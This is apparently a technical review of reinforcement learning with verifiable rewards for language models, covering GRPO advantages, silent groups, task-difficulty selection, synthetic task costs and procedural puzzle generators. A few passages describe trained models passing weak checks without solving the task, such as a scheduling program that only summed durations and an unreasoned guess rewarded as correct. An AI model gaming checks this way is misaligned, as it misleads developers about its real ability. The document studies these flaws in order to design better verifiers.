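# Sample-efficient synthetic data for reinforcement learning of language models: methods, limits and evaluation

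## Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and what counts as a sample

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program scores each attempt, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The method became prominent with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and developers now use it for mathematics, programming and work with software tools. It uses up many tasks, and writing suitable ones by hand takes time and money. Developers have therefore turned to synthetic data, which consists of tasks, answers, checks or entire practice environments that programs and other models produce. Attempts cost money too, so developers want the model to learn as much as possible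 from each one.

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model on people's preferences and uses that model to score answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert contrasts this method with RLVR using two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, which has no single correct version, so somebody or something has to judge its clarity and completeness. The other asks for a sum, which can be checked by comparing the response with the correct answer. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the name RLVR, recalls that the original plan was to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The present name fits better because a programming task can have many correct solutions, and running tests can verify one that nobody has written down.

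### One task, eight attempts

In one of Lambert's examples, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. A *task* in RLVR is the prompt and whatever is needed to score an answer, which here means the stored number 77 and a rule for finding the model's final answer. The model usually puts that answer in a typeset box so that a short search pattern can extract it. The *verifier* is the program that extracts the answer and compares it with the stored one. The model being trained is the *policy*, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the starting state and each new piece of text as an action, with the reward typically given once, at the end of the response.

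Suppose the policy now makes eight complete attempts, or *rollouts*, which differ because the model samples its words at random. Two rollouts end in 77. Two end in 78 because they count 1 as a prime, and two end in 75 because they leave out 2. One stops short of 19 and gives 58, and one includes 9 and gives 86. The verifier returns 1 for the two rollouts that end in 77 and 0 for the other six, so the *pass rate* on this task is 25%. Because the verifier checks only the final number, a rollout that reached 77 through two mistakes that cancel would also get a 1. This is a mild case of the verifier errors that any pipeline has to guard against.

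Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns these scores into a change in the model. Its predecessor trained a further model, of about the same size as the policy, to estimate how well the policy ought to do. GRPO drops that model and takes the average of the group as the yardstick. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for the $G$ rollouts on one task, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

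$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In the example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the eight values sum to zero. A correct rollout gets a larger value when fewer rollouts are correct. If four of the eight were correct, each correct rollout would get +1 and each wrong one −1. If seven were correct, each correct rollout would get only +0.38, and the wrong one would get −2.65.

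Published figures differ slightly because some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when they compute the standard deviation. Yamani's *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath* gets ±0.94 for a group with four correct answers out of eight, where the formula above gives ±1. Dividing by $G-1$ changes the advantages in the prime-number group to +1.62 and −0.54. If all groups are the same size, the choice only rescales every advantage by the same factor.

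In the update, every piece of text in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage. The training step raises the probability of text with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. A cap limits how much any single change can count. In Yamani's illustration, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a factor of 1.4, but with a cap of 0.2 the objective counts only a factor of 1.2. A penalty also discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy. Nothing in the procedure identifies the mistake in a failed rollout. Counting 1 as a prime becomes less likely because it appeared in rollouts that scored below average, and every sound step in those rollouts becomes less likely to the same degree. These unintended effects average out only over many rollouts on many tasks.

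If all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and the group gives no signal. Such *silent groups* are the main reason task difficulty matters so much.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, on 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts per question for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

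### Why checkable tasks run short

DeepSeek's reasoning tasks for R1 consisted of 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 software bugs with tests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The company left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually discard problems with long or open-ended solutions, such as medical diagnosis, because the answers cannot be checked automatically.

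A reward can be computed without a stored answer. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with a verifier instead, because many problems have several valid solutions and are easier to check than to solve. For example, a few lines of code can check a completed Sudoku grid without knowing the solution. Verifiers make many more problems usable for training, but someone still has to write them.

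Tasks for agents, models that act through software, need more parts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a prompt, a grader and an *environment*: the actions open to the model and the files, applications and settings that determine what those actions do. A copy of a spreadsheet program is an environment; "make a pivot table of revenue by region", with a check on the result, is one task within it. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds a fixed starting state $E_0$ and a reference finished state $E^*$, and requires of the verifier $R$ that

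$$R(E_0) = 0, \qquad R(E^*) = 1$$

The check must fail before the agent has done anything and pass on a properly finished example. This is a sensible but weak minimum, because a verifier that only checks for a file with the right name could meet both conditions while accepting an empty file.

Getting all these parts to agree takes skilled labour. Barber and Denain's interviewees said one task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000, so 10,000 tasks would typically cost $2 million to $20 million. The same article cites an estimate by the company Mechanize that training on each task uses about $2,400 of compute. On those figures, a cheap but faulty task can waste more money in compute than it cost to write. Several interviewees also thought quality control was harder than finding experts.

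As a model improves, fewer tasks remain useful for training, because it solves more of them on every attempt and never solves some of the rest. Lu and colleagues found that after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still produced a mixture of successes and failures on only about 25% of its 136,000 tasks. A stronger model with 4 billion parameters levelled off or got worse after about 300 steps of the same recipe. Further training on the old tasks lowered its average score across 15 benchmarks by 0.79%, while adding new tasks raised it by 2.27%. The gain is modest, and the team created the new tasks itself.

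Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. *CUA-Gym* (2026) compared training on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 computer-use tasks with all other settings fixed. The larger sets gave better results throughout training, and performance with the largest was still improving when training ended. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which varies the training set from 8 tasks to 2,048, treats further updates as providing little new signal once the training reward stops rising. A fixed set of tasks is therefore useful for only a limited amount of training, and that amount may be small for a stronger model.

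### What the word "synthetic" covers

Any part of a task can be synthetic, and datasets described as synthetic may have little else in common. Lu and colleagues have a model write a multiple-choice question and its wrong options, but the right option is a passage cut from the source text. DeepSeek instead used 7,655 human-written problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder. The sites do not publish their tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test cases. The developers used known correct submissions to remove invalid cases, then kept the cases that known wrong submissions failed.

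The reference answer may be the synthetic part, as when a model solves a problem and its solution becomes the key. If that solution is wrong, training rewards rollouts that match it and penalises correct ones. Agents often train in a replica of a real environment. Barber and Denain report figures of about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. He and colleagues go furthest and generate nearly everything. Starting from about 100 topic keywords, a model writes code that produces problem instances, words the questions and checks the answers.

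### Four ways to be sample-efficient

"Sample" can also mean different things. Researchers may call a method sample-efficient because it needs fewer distinct tasks, rollouts, training steps or human labels, but reducing one of these does not necessarily reduce the others.

The most striking results concern the number of distinct tasks used in training. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, cite work in which training on a single example performed comparably to training on 7,500. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) constructs one artificial problem that combines several disciplines, and finds it more effective than any single natural problem tried. But the model may attempt the same task many times. Lambert notes that RLVR can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few data points, and every pass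 requires fresh rollouts.

Generating rollouts also takes time and compute. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish a shortage of outside supervision, such as expert annotation, from a shortage of experience generated by the model itself. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) measured ordinary GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that generating rollouts took at least half of the total time.

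The number of training steps is easy to misread because the amount of work in a step varies. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) writes the rollouts in a step as $P \cdot G$, the number of prompts times the number of rollouts for each. A step with 8 prompts and 8 rollouts each uses 64 rollouts, and one with 32 prompts and 4 rollouts each uses 128. Changing the split between prompts and rollouts per prompt can change which of two task-selection methods looks better.

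A made-up example shows how a run can take fewer training steps but draw more tasks in each one. An ordinary run draws 32 tasks per step, and about half of the groups are silent. A second run draws 64 tasks per step, discards the silent groups and trains on the 32 or so that remain. Its steps are more informative, so it reaches the same test score in fewer of them.

| | Ordinary run | Run that discards silent groups |
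|---|---|---|
| Tasks drawn per step | 32 | 64 |
| Rollouts per task | 8 | 8 |
| Steps to reach the target score | 200 | 120 |
| Tasks drawn in total | 6,400 | 7,680 |
| Rollouts in total | 51,200 | 61,440 |

The second run takes 40% fewer steps but uses 20% more rollouts. If people write every task and no task repeats, they also have to write 1,280 more.

Real comparisons show the same pattern. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) compares this kind of over-drawing, known as dynamic sampling, with a method that predicts a task's difficulty before generating rollouts for it. The two methods performed equally well for the same number of training steps, but the predictive method needed far fewer rollouts to reach comparable accuracy.

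*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar tradeoff between 64 and 5 rollouts per problem on school arithmetic problems. The model learned more from each problem and took fewer steps with 64 rollouts. Using 5 took less compute to reach the same accuracy early in training, though this advantage shrank later.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a single measure, the resources needed to reach a target quality. A method can reduce these by needing less rollout work or by running the work faster. Only 12 of the 80 methods surveyed have reported gains on both, so most published savings leave part of the total resource use unexamined. A full account would also include the resources used to generate and check the tasks.

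A developer building this kind of pipeline first has to set the difficulty of the tasks, because a group of attempts that all earn the same reward gives no training signal, whatever the source of the task. The next step is to choose that source: a program that generates puzzles, existing text turned into questions, a model that sets its own problems, or a simulated workplace for an agent. All of these produce some faulty answers and checks, so the developer needs to test the rewards before dividing the budget between new tasks, new kinds of task and repeated attempts at old ones. During training, they also have to watch for skills that do not transfer beyond the generated tasks and for self-generated data that gets worse from round to round. Evaluation comes last, but the baseline and the unit for measuring resource use are best fixed before the first run.

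## Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A task's pass rate determines how often its groups of rollouts are silent. Suppose the model solves a task with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

A group of 8 rollouts on the same task gives no learning signal if all 8 pass or all 8 fail. At a pass rate of 0.5, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups. The chance that all 8 fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, at a pass rate of 0.1, and 85% at 0.02.

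| Pass rate | Reward variance | Useful groups out of 1,000 | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 992 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 570 | 14 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 149 | 54 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model solves 98% of the time wastes as many groups as one that it solves 2% of the time. Larger groups are more often useful, but hard tasks still need many rollouts. With 64 rollouts per task, 73% of the groups at a pass rate of 0.02 are useful, which works out to about 88 rollouts for each useful group.

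The reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. Researchers often use this variance as a measure of *learnability*, how much a task can teach the model at its present level. A simple model in which training raises a score $s$ and the pass rate is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ shows why. The slope of $p$ with respect to $s$ is also $p(1-p)$, so the same small increase in $s$ raises the pass rate about 13 times as much at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.02$.

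Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give a more formal argument. They consider the distance between the starting policy and the best policy available under a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the start. For one task with a 0-or-1 reward, that distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

$$D = \ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

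They state that $D$ is never less than $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$ and conclude that tasks of middling difficulty are best. The strict bound is false, since at $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, $D$ is 0.120, below the claimed minimum of 0.125. The expression is a good approximation only when the penalty is strong. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, $D$ is greatest at a pass rate of about 0.1. A hard task can therefore leave the model with more to learn, but the model learns slowly from it because successes are rare. The support for middling tasks comes from the silent-group calculation and from experiments.

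### Estimating a pass rate

A task's true pass rate, $p$, can only be estimated. An estimate from $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. When $p$ is 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.09 with 32. When $p$ is 0.1, it is 0.11 with 8 rollouts and 0.05 with 32.

Errors of this size put many tasks in the wrong class. If "medium" means 3 to 5 successes out of 8, a task with a true pass rate of 0.5 misses that range 29% of the time. With 8 attempts, a task with a pass rate of 0.1 has no successes, and so looks impossible, 43% of the time. With 32 attempts, this happens only 3% of the time. Even 64 failures in a row are weak evidence that the model cannot solve a task, since a task with a pass rate of 0.02 produces such a run 27% of the time.

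Pass rates also change as the model learns. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 school arithmetic problems through a training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 32 rollouts per problem at each checkpoint. The average pass rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Of the 270 problems that began between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 (21%) were still in that range at the end, and 104 others had moved into it. Sampling error accounts for some of this movement. The difficulty ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the start and the end. Old estimates can therefore still predict fairly well which of two tasks is harder, even though they are poor at identifying which tasks are now of medium difficulty.

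### What it costs to select tasks

The simplest procedure is to measure pass rates before training and keep the tasks in a chosen range. To reduce the amount of measuring, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, first removed tasks that resembled one another, then sampled mostly tasks of medium difficulty from the rest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected 20% averaged 61.4% over five benchmarks, against 61.7% with all the tasks and 56.3% with a random 20%. All three runs used the same number of training rollouts, so the selection reduced the number of tasks needed but not the amount of generation during training. The tasks were selected for both variety and difficulty, so the result does not isolate the effect of difficulty. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DE-Venus*, similarly filter by pass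 rate and then rank the remaining tasks by the model's uncertainty.

Developers can instead discard unsuitable groups during training. Bae and colleagues generated 16 rollouts per task and kept drawing tasks until 16 had pass rates inside a set range. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average over five mathematics benchmarks was 26.3% without filtering, 27.3% after removing silent groups and 30.1% after keeping only pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same settings gave 39.6%, 39.9% and 41.8%, so most of the gain in both models came from narrowing the range.

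The smaller model's scores are noisy, though. Removing only the all-failed groups gave 24.9% and removing only the all-correct ones gave 24.2%, both below the unfiltered run, although neither type of group contributes to the reward signal. The AIME set has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the largest gain on that test, 10 points, amounts to three problems.

A narrow range also rejects good tasks. With 16 rollouts, a filter for success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 accepts only tasks with 7, 8 or 9 successes, so a task with a true rate of 0.5 is rejected 45% of the time. In Bae and colleagues' runs, training with this filter passed the unfiltered model's best score in the fewest steps, but it could take longer overall because filling each batch took many more rollouts.

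Generating rollouts takes most of the time in a training step. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, timed a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the rollouts for one step took 320 seconds and the model update 36 seconds. Discarding a group after generating it can therefore save only part of those 36 seconds. Their comparison also gives little support to difficulty filters. After 1,000 steps, the average on the two targeted benchmarks was 69.4% with the full dataset, 69.3% with selection by pass rate and 69.1% with selection by learnability. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward, reached 66.1%, but it also changes other parts of training, so the lower score may have another cause.

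Predicting a problem's difficulty from earlier rollouts avoids most of the compute needed to measure it directly. One common approach starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adds the real results, so 3 successes in 8 attempts give an estimated success rate of 4/10. In *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) pool these counts across problems with similar text, so they can estimate difficulty even for a problem the model has not attempted. They compared their predictor with direct measurement on 150,000 problems, using two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Compute is given in hours on one Nvidia A100 chip.

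| Method | Extra A100-hours | Average error in the pass rate | Correlation with measured difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure once, before training | 30–33 | 0.14 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Measure before every step | 45–48 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Predict from earlier rollouts | 0.12 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.78–0.84 |

The predictor's average error was slightly smaller than the single early measurement's for one of the two models (0.131 against 0.137) and larger for the other (0.183 against 0.135). Its clear advantage is in ranking, which matters more for selection. When Liu and colleagues added the predictor to three existing scheduling methods and kept the generation budget fixed, the larger model's score on a set of 500 competition problems rose by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Tang and colleagues also skipped rollouts on tasks whose recent history suggested little left to explore, and occasionally returned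 to neglected ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model used 40% of the rollouts and 57% of the time of full training, and still averaged 61.1%.

### Help on tasks the model never solves

No selection rule can get a training signal from a task that the model always fails. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found 147 problems in a set of 2,000 on which all 64 attempts failed. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on the whole set, a 1.7-billion-parameter model still failed all eight attempts on more than 75% of those 147 problems.

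Zhu and Han had a stronger model write a step-by-step solution to each problem and put the opening steps into the prompt as a hint. At least one of eight attempts succeeded on 2% of the problems with no hint, 34% with a quarter of the solution, 54% with half, and 85% with all of it. Varying the length of the hint can thus turn a problem that is too hard into a series of easier ones.

At the start of training, the procedure may show the model every step of a problem's solution. Each time it visits a problem, it picks at random how many steps to show, up to the current limit for that problem. If at least half of the rollouts succeed, that number becomes the new limit, which never rises. Over time, the model sees more of the problems without any hint.

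Zhu and Han trained on 128 of these problems and compared the result with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000. The larger model averaged 47.3% over nine benchmarks, against 44.3% with GRPO, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0% against 31.3%. Ordinary GRPO did slightly better on new problems from the same source. Training the larger model to copy the same written solutions gave only 39.8%, so imitation does not explain the gain. The difference was largest in pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. On 90 AIME problems with 256 attempts each, the larger model reached 70% after training with hints and 60% after ordinary GRPO.

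The sixteenfold saving in data reported in this comparison is only a reduction in the number of distinct training problems. Each run used about 1.2 million rollouts (1,200 steps, 128 prompts per step, 8 rollouts per prompt). Finding the unsolvable problems required all 2,000 candidates and another 128,000 rollouts, and the hints required a much stronger teacher.

### Middling tasks or the hardest

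In several experiments, models improved most when trained on tasks of medium difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) grouped tasks by how often the model solved them in eight attempts and trained on each group separately. Medium tasks gave the largest gains and hard tasks the smallest, while training on easy and medium tasks together worked better than training on the full set. In further runs on one task at a time, some hard tasks improved the model and others left it worse than before training. One reason was that the verifier sometimes rewarded a lucky guess. On a geometry problem, the model wrote "40" with no reasoning and received full reward. When only one of eight rollouts succeeds, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, so a single guess can have a large effect on the update.

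*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports a similar pattern with competition problems that people had graded from 1 to 5. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on levels 1 to 3 solved 29.0% of level 4 problems, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels. Less training does not explain the difference, because a random subset of the same size did worse than the full set.

By contrast, Zhu and Han cite *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus et al., 2025), which found that the hardest problems produced the largest gains. Li and colleagues found that moderately hard problems helped. They re-estimated difficulty during training and used only tasks within a set difficulty range, which they raised whenever progress stopped. The figures below are averages over three runs.

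| Training | Successes out of 8 on the tasks in use | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | any | 64.4% |
| All tasks, easy to hard, in an order fixed beforehand | any | 65.2% |
| Medium tasks throughout | 3–5 | 64.5% |
| Staged, up to moderately hard tasks | from 5–7 down to 2–4 | 65.9% |
| The same, plus 100 updates on harder tasks | 1–3 | 64.1% |

Training on medium tasks throughout barely improved on ordinary GRPO. The staged run did better in all three repetitions, even though the first three methods were reported at their best test score from any point in training, while the staged checkpoint was chosen without looking at the test. But the differences are small, the experiment used one small model and one set of school problems, and a fixed order based on old estimates came within a point of the best result.

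Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of "hard", which can mean no successes in eight attempts, one to three successes, or a high difficulty rating from a human. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* widened a training pool from tasks that the model solved at least once in two attempts to those it solved at least once in eight, and results almost always improved. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that tasks the model solves only occasionally are worth including. The evidence conflicts mainly over tasks that the model almost never solves.

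The right difficulty also depends on whether rollouts or tasks are more expensive. At a pass rate of 0.02, a developer needs 54 rollouts per useful group, which is inefficient if generation is the main expense. If each task costs hundreds of dollars to write, a harder task may be worth more because it stays useful for longer. Once a task has gone from a pass rate of 0.5 to 0.95, 66% of its groups of eight contain only successes and give no training signal. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) found that easier tasks gave larger gains early in training and harder ones helped more after progress had levelled off. A reasonable default is to start with tasks of medium difficulty, move towards those with two to four successes in eight, and use hints for tasks the model never solves.

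### Rewriting problems to a target difficulty

A developer can also generate tasks of a chosen difficulty. Some task-generating programs adjust the difficulty of their tasks, and some training methods reward a model for posing problems at the right level. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula*, used a simpler method, in which a "teacher" model receives no training but revises its problems after seeing how a "student" performed on them.

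The process starts with a fragment of code, either 25 to 50 lines from a public collection or a solution to a real contest problem. The teacher writes a function inspired by it, along with several inputs and a short hint. Running the function on the inputs gives the correct outputs. The student sees the hint and some of the input–output pairs, and makes 32 attempts to write a function that also gives the right outputs on the hidden pairs. Sancaktar and colleagues had tried 8 attempts but found the pass rates too noisy.

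The teacher then receives the pass rate with examples of good and bad solutions, and rewrites the problem. It aims for a harder version if the rate is above 0.65 and an easier one if it is zero. Each fragment goes through six turns, for a total of 192 student attempts. In one example, the first problem was to count the combinations of dice rolls that add up to a given total, and the student solved it in 87.5% of attempts. The teacher then added a limit on the number of dice, and the rate fell to 25%.

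A high pass rate can be the result of weak tests rather than an easy problem. In one task, the student had to write a program to check whether a set of jobs with dependencies and deadlines could finish in time, and it passed on every attempt. Some of its programs only added up the durations, which happened to give the right answer on all the test cases. The teacher saw this in the sample solutions and wrote a new version of the task, which the student solved 62.5% of the time.

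Revision produced about four times as many usable problems as the same number of independent single-turn attempts, mainly by reducing formatting errors and excessive difficulty. However, the teacher was GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the student was the same model with a lower reasoning setting. The models that Sancaktar and colleagues went on to train had only 8 or 32 billion parameters, so a problem labelled "medium" may well have been hard for them.

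**Adding synthetic problems.** An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model levelled off early when trained on 25,000 real contest problems, and using 81,000 did not bring a proportional gain. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 made scores rise faster for all three models tested on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The number of training steps stayed fixed, so each problem appeared less often. The mixture also beat the 81,000 real problems on every part of LiveCodeBench except the medium-difficulty one. On mathematics, the Llama model and the larger Qwen model improved, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed level or declined slightly. The paper presents most of these results as training curves averaged over two or three runs, so the gains are hard to state exactly.

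Training on synthetic problems alone could match training on real ones on LiveCodeBench overall. However, most of the gain came from the benchmark's easy problems, and performance on its medium problems fell. The filter had kept every problem with a pass rate between 0.01 and 0.97, which left a training set of mostly easy problems.

Three runs used sets of 3,036 problems each, one easy (student pass rates of 0.81–0.91), one medium (0.41–0.59) and one hard (0.05–0.16). The easy set gave the fastest early progress. The medium set gave equal or better results overall, and the best results on LiveCodeBench's medium and hard problems. Progress on the hard set was slow, and its results fell behind on programming but remained competitive on mathematics.

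Sancaktar and colleagues also tested whether easier versions of a hard problem work as stepping stones. They had the teacher write a medium and an easy version of each of 1,012 hard problems, forming chains. A chain might begin with finding the angle between two compass bearings and end with finding the smallest sector that covers every road leaving a junction. The control set contained unrelated problems with the same pass rates. The chains helped the model solve more of the medium and hard training problems, but benchmark scores barely changed. The gain was modest when training switched sharply from easy to medium to hard, and there was no consistent gain when training mixed the levels.

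**Forward and reverse curricula.** Another set of runs used broader difficulty ranges and changed the order of difficulty over 40,000 steps. Sampling all levels equally gave poor results because the easy problems dominated. Models trained in the usual order, from easy to hard, learned quickly but did less well on harder test problems. Sancaktar and colleagues suspected that early training on easy problems makes the model less likely to try different approaches later, so they also reversed the order. Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones improved the medium scores but did little for the hard ones. Once the easier problems dominated, at around step 20,000, scores on medium and hard problems stopped improving or fell slightly. Models that started with the hardest problems learned more slowly, and their results varied much more between runs.

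The medium-first schedule never used the easiest or hardest problems, so its advantage over the usual order may come from omitting them rather than from reversing the order. Sancaktar and colleagues say that its advantage over medium problems alone needs further study. The late decline fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model benefits from somewhat harder tasks as it improves.

The last comparison tested one environment against four, with the total fixed at 20,000 synthetic problems. One run used only function-writing tasks. The other used 5,000 of those and 5,000 of each of three other types: finding an input that produces a given output, predicting the output for a given input, and finding an input that makes a program fail its test. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher on mathematics when trained on the mixture. On LiveCodeBench, training on the mixture gave slightly lower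 scores with one attempt and higher scores with ten, and it avoided the bias towards easy problems. Llama scored higher on mathematics and ten-attempt programming when trained on the four-type mixture than when trained on 25,000 real problems. The Llama comparison had no run with a single synthetic type, so it cannot separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of synthetic problems in general.

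## Generating tasks with a program

Sancaktar and colleagues had a model attempt each problem many times to steer the problem towards a useful difficulty. For many puzzles, a short program can set the difficulty without using a model. This kind of program, called a *procedural generator*, takes a random seed and one or more difficulty settings, and returns a prompt and a way to check the answer. Each new seed gives a new task with almost no computation.

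### A generator for one small puzzle

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, describe a generator for route puzzles. One-way roads connect a few towns, and the model must find a route that visits every town exactly once. The program works in four steps:

1. It adds 3 to the difficulty level to get the number of towns. Level 2 gives five towns, numbered 0 to 4.
2. It shuffles the towns, say into the order 3, 0, 4, 1, 2, and adds a road from each town to the next. The map now has at least one valid route.
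3. It adds random roads as decoys, say from 2 to 3, from 0 to 1 and from 4 to 3.
4. It inserts the list of roads into a fixed text template, which becomes the prompt.

The program chose a route before it finished the map, so it never has to solve the puzzle. The check confirms that the answer names each of the five towns once and that each of the four steps follows a listed road, so it does not need the stored route either. In this example, the decoy from 2 to 3 creates other valid routes, such as 0, 4, 1, 2, 3. A check that compared answers with the stored route would reject them.

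Five towns can be arranged in only 120 orders, so trying them all is easy. At level 10 there are 13 towns and about 6.2 billion orders, but checking an answer takes only 12 road look-ups. Some methods are better than trying every order, but no known method stays fast on every large map. A developer can therefore pose and score problems that neither the developer nor any available model can solve.

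The verifier can also give partial credit. In Zeng and colleagues' version, an unreadable answer scores −1 and a route that repeats or omits a town scores −0.5. Any other answer scores its share of valid steps raised to the fifth power, so an answer with one bad step in four scores 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. Rollouts that all fail can then receive different rewards, so the group still provides a training signal.

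Other generators also work backwards from an answer. For calculus problems, the program makes up a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with that derivative. Starting with a random function to integrate would be riskier, because many functions have no integral that can be written as a standard formula. Working backwards is unnecessary for tasks such as sorting a list, which a program can do reliably but the model must do without running code.

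Difficulty depends on more than one setting. More towns usually make the route harder to find, but the number of decoys matters too. With no decoys, the route can be read straight off the map, and with very many, almost any order of towns works. The generator in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) has separate settings for the length of a logical proof and the number of plausible conclusions to choose from. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that covering both longer reasoning and more distracting detail worked better than varying only one.

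### Reasoning Gym and Reasoning Core

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library of more than 100 generators, including 32 for algorithms, 18 for games and smaller groups for algebra, logic, geometry and other subjects. Typical tasks are 4×4 Sudoku, shortest paths through a grid and puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Sorting tasks use lists of 3 to 10 numbers in the easy setting and 50 to 100 in the hard setting.

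Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on one category at a time and tested it on an unseen task from the same category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic and from 0% to 3.3% in games. Each test had only 50 problems, so the gain in games is equivalent to solving one or two more puzzles.

Some gains across categories were larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry scores from 0.8% to 23.2%. Scores fell in only 3 of the 16 combinations tested, each time by a small amount. Part of the improvement may come from learning the answer format, which training also rewarded.

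The gains on outside benchmarks were less even, and only one was large. The Qwen model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 48.5% to 58.2% after training on the library's mathematics tasks. The score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta, rose from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, both models gained 0.5 points, which is less than the standard error.

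*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) has fewer but more general tasks than Reasoning Gym. Reasoning Gym has separate generators for planning puzzles such as Sokoban and the Towers of Hanoi, whereas Reasoning Core generates new actions, conditions and effects for each planning problem. Other tasks cover formal logic, grammars, cause and effect, and systems of equations. The equation generator starts from a known solution and mixes the equations together, then sometimes removes one or adds a contradiction. One prompt gives only X1 + 13 = 0 and X3 − 21 = 0 and asks for X2, so the right answer is "Multiple solutions". For the more complex subjects, established theorem provers, planners and algebra programs check the answers.

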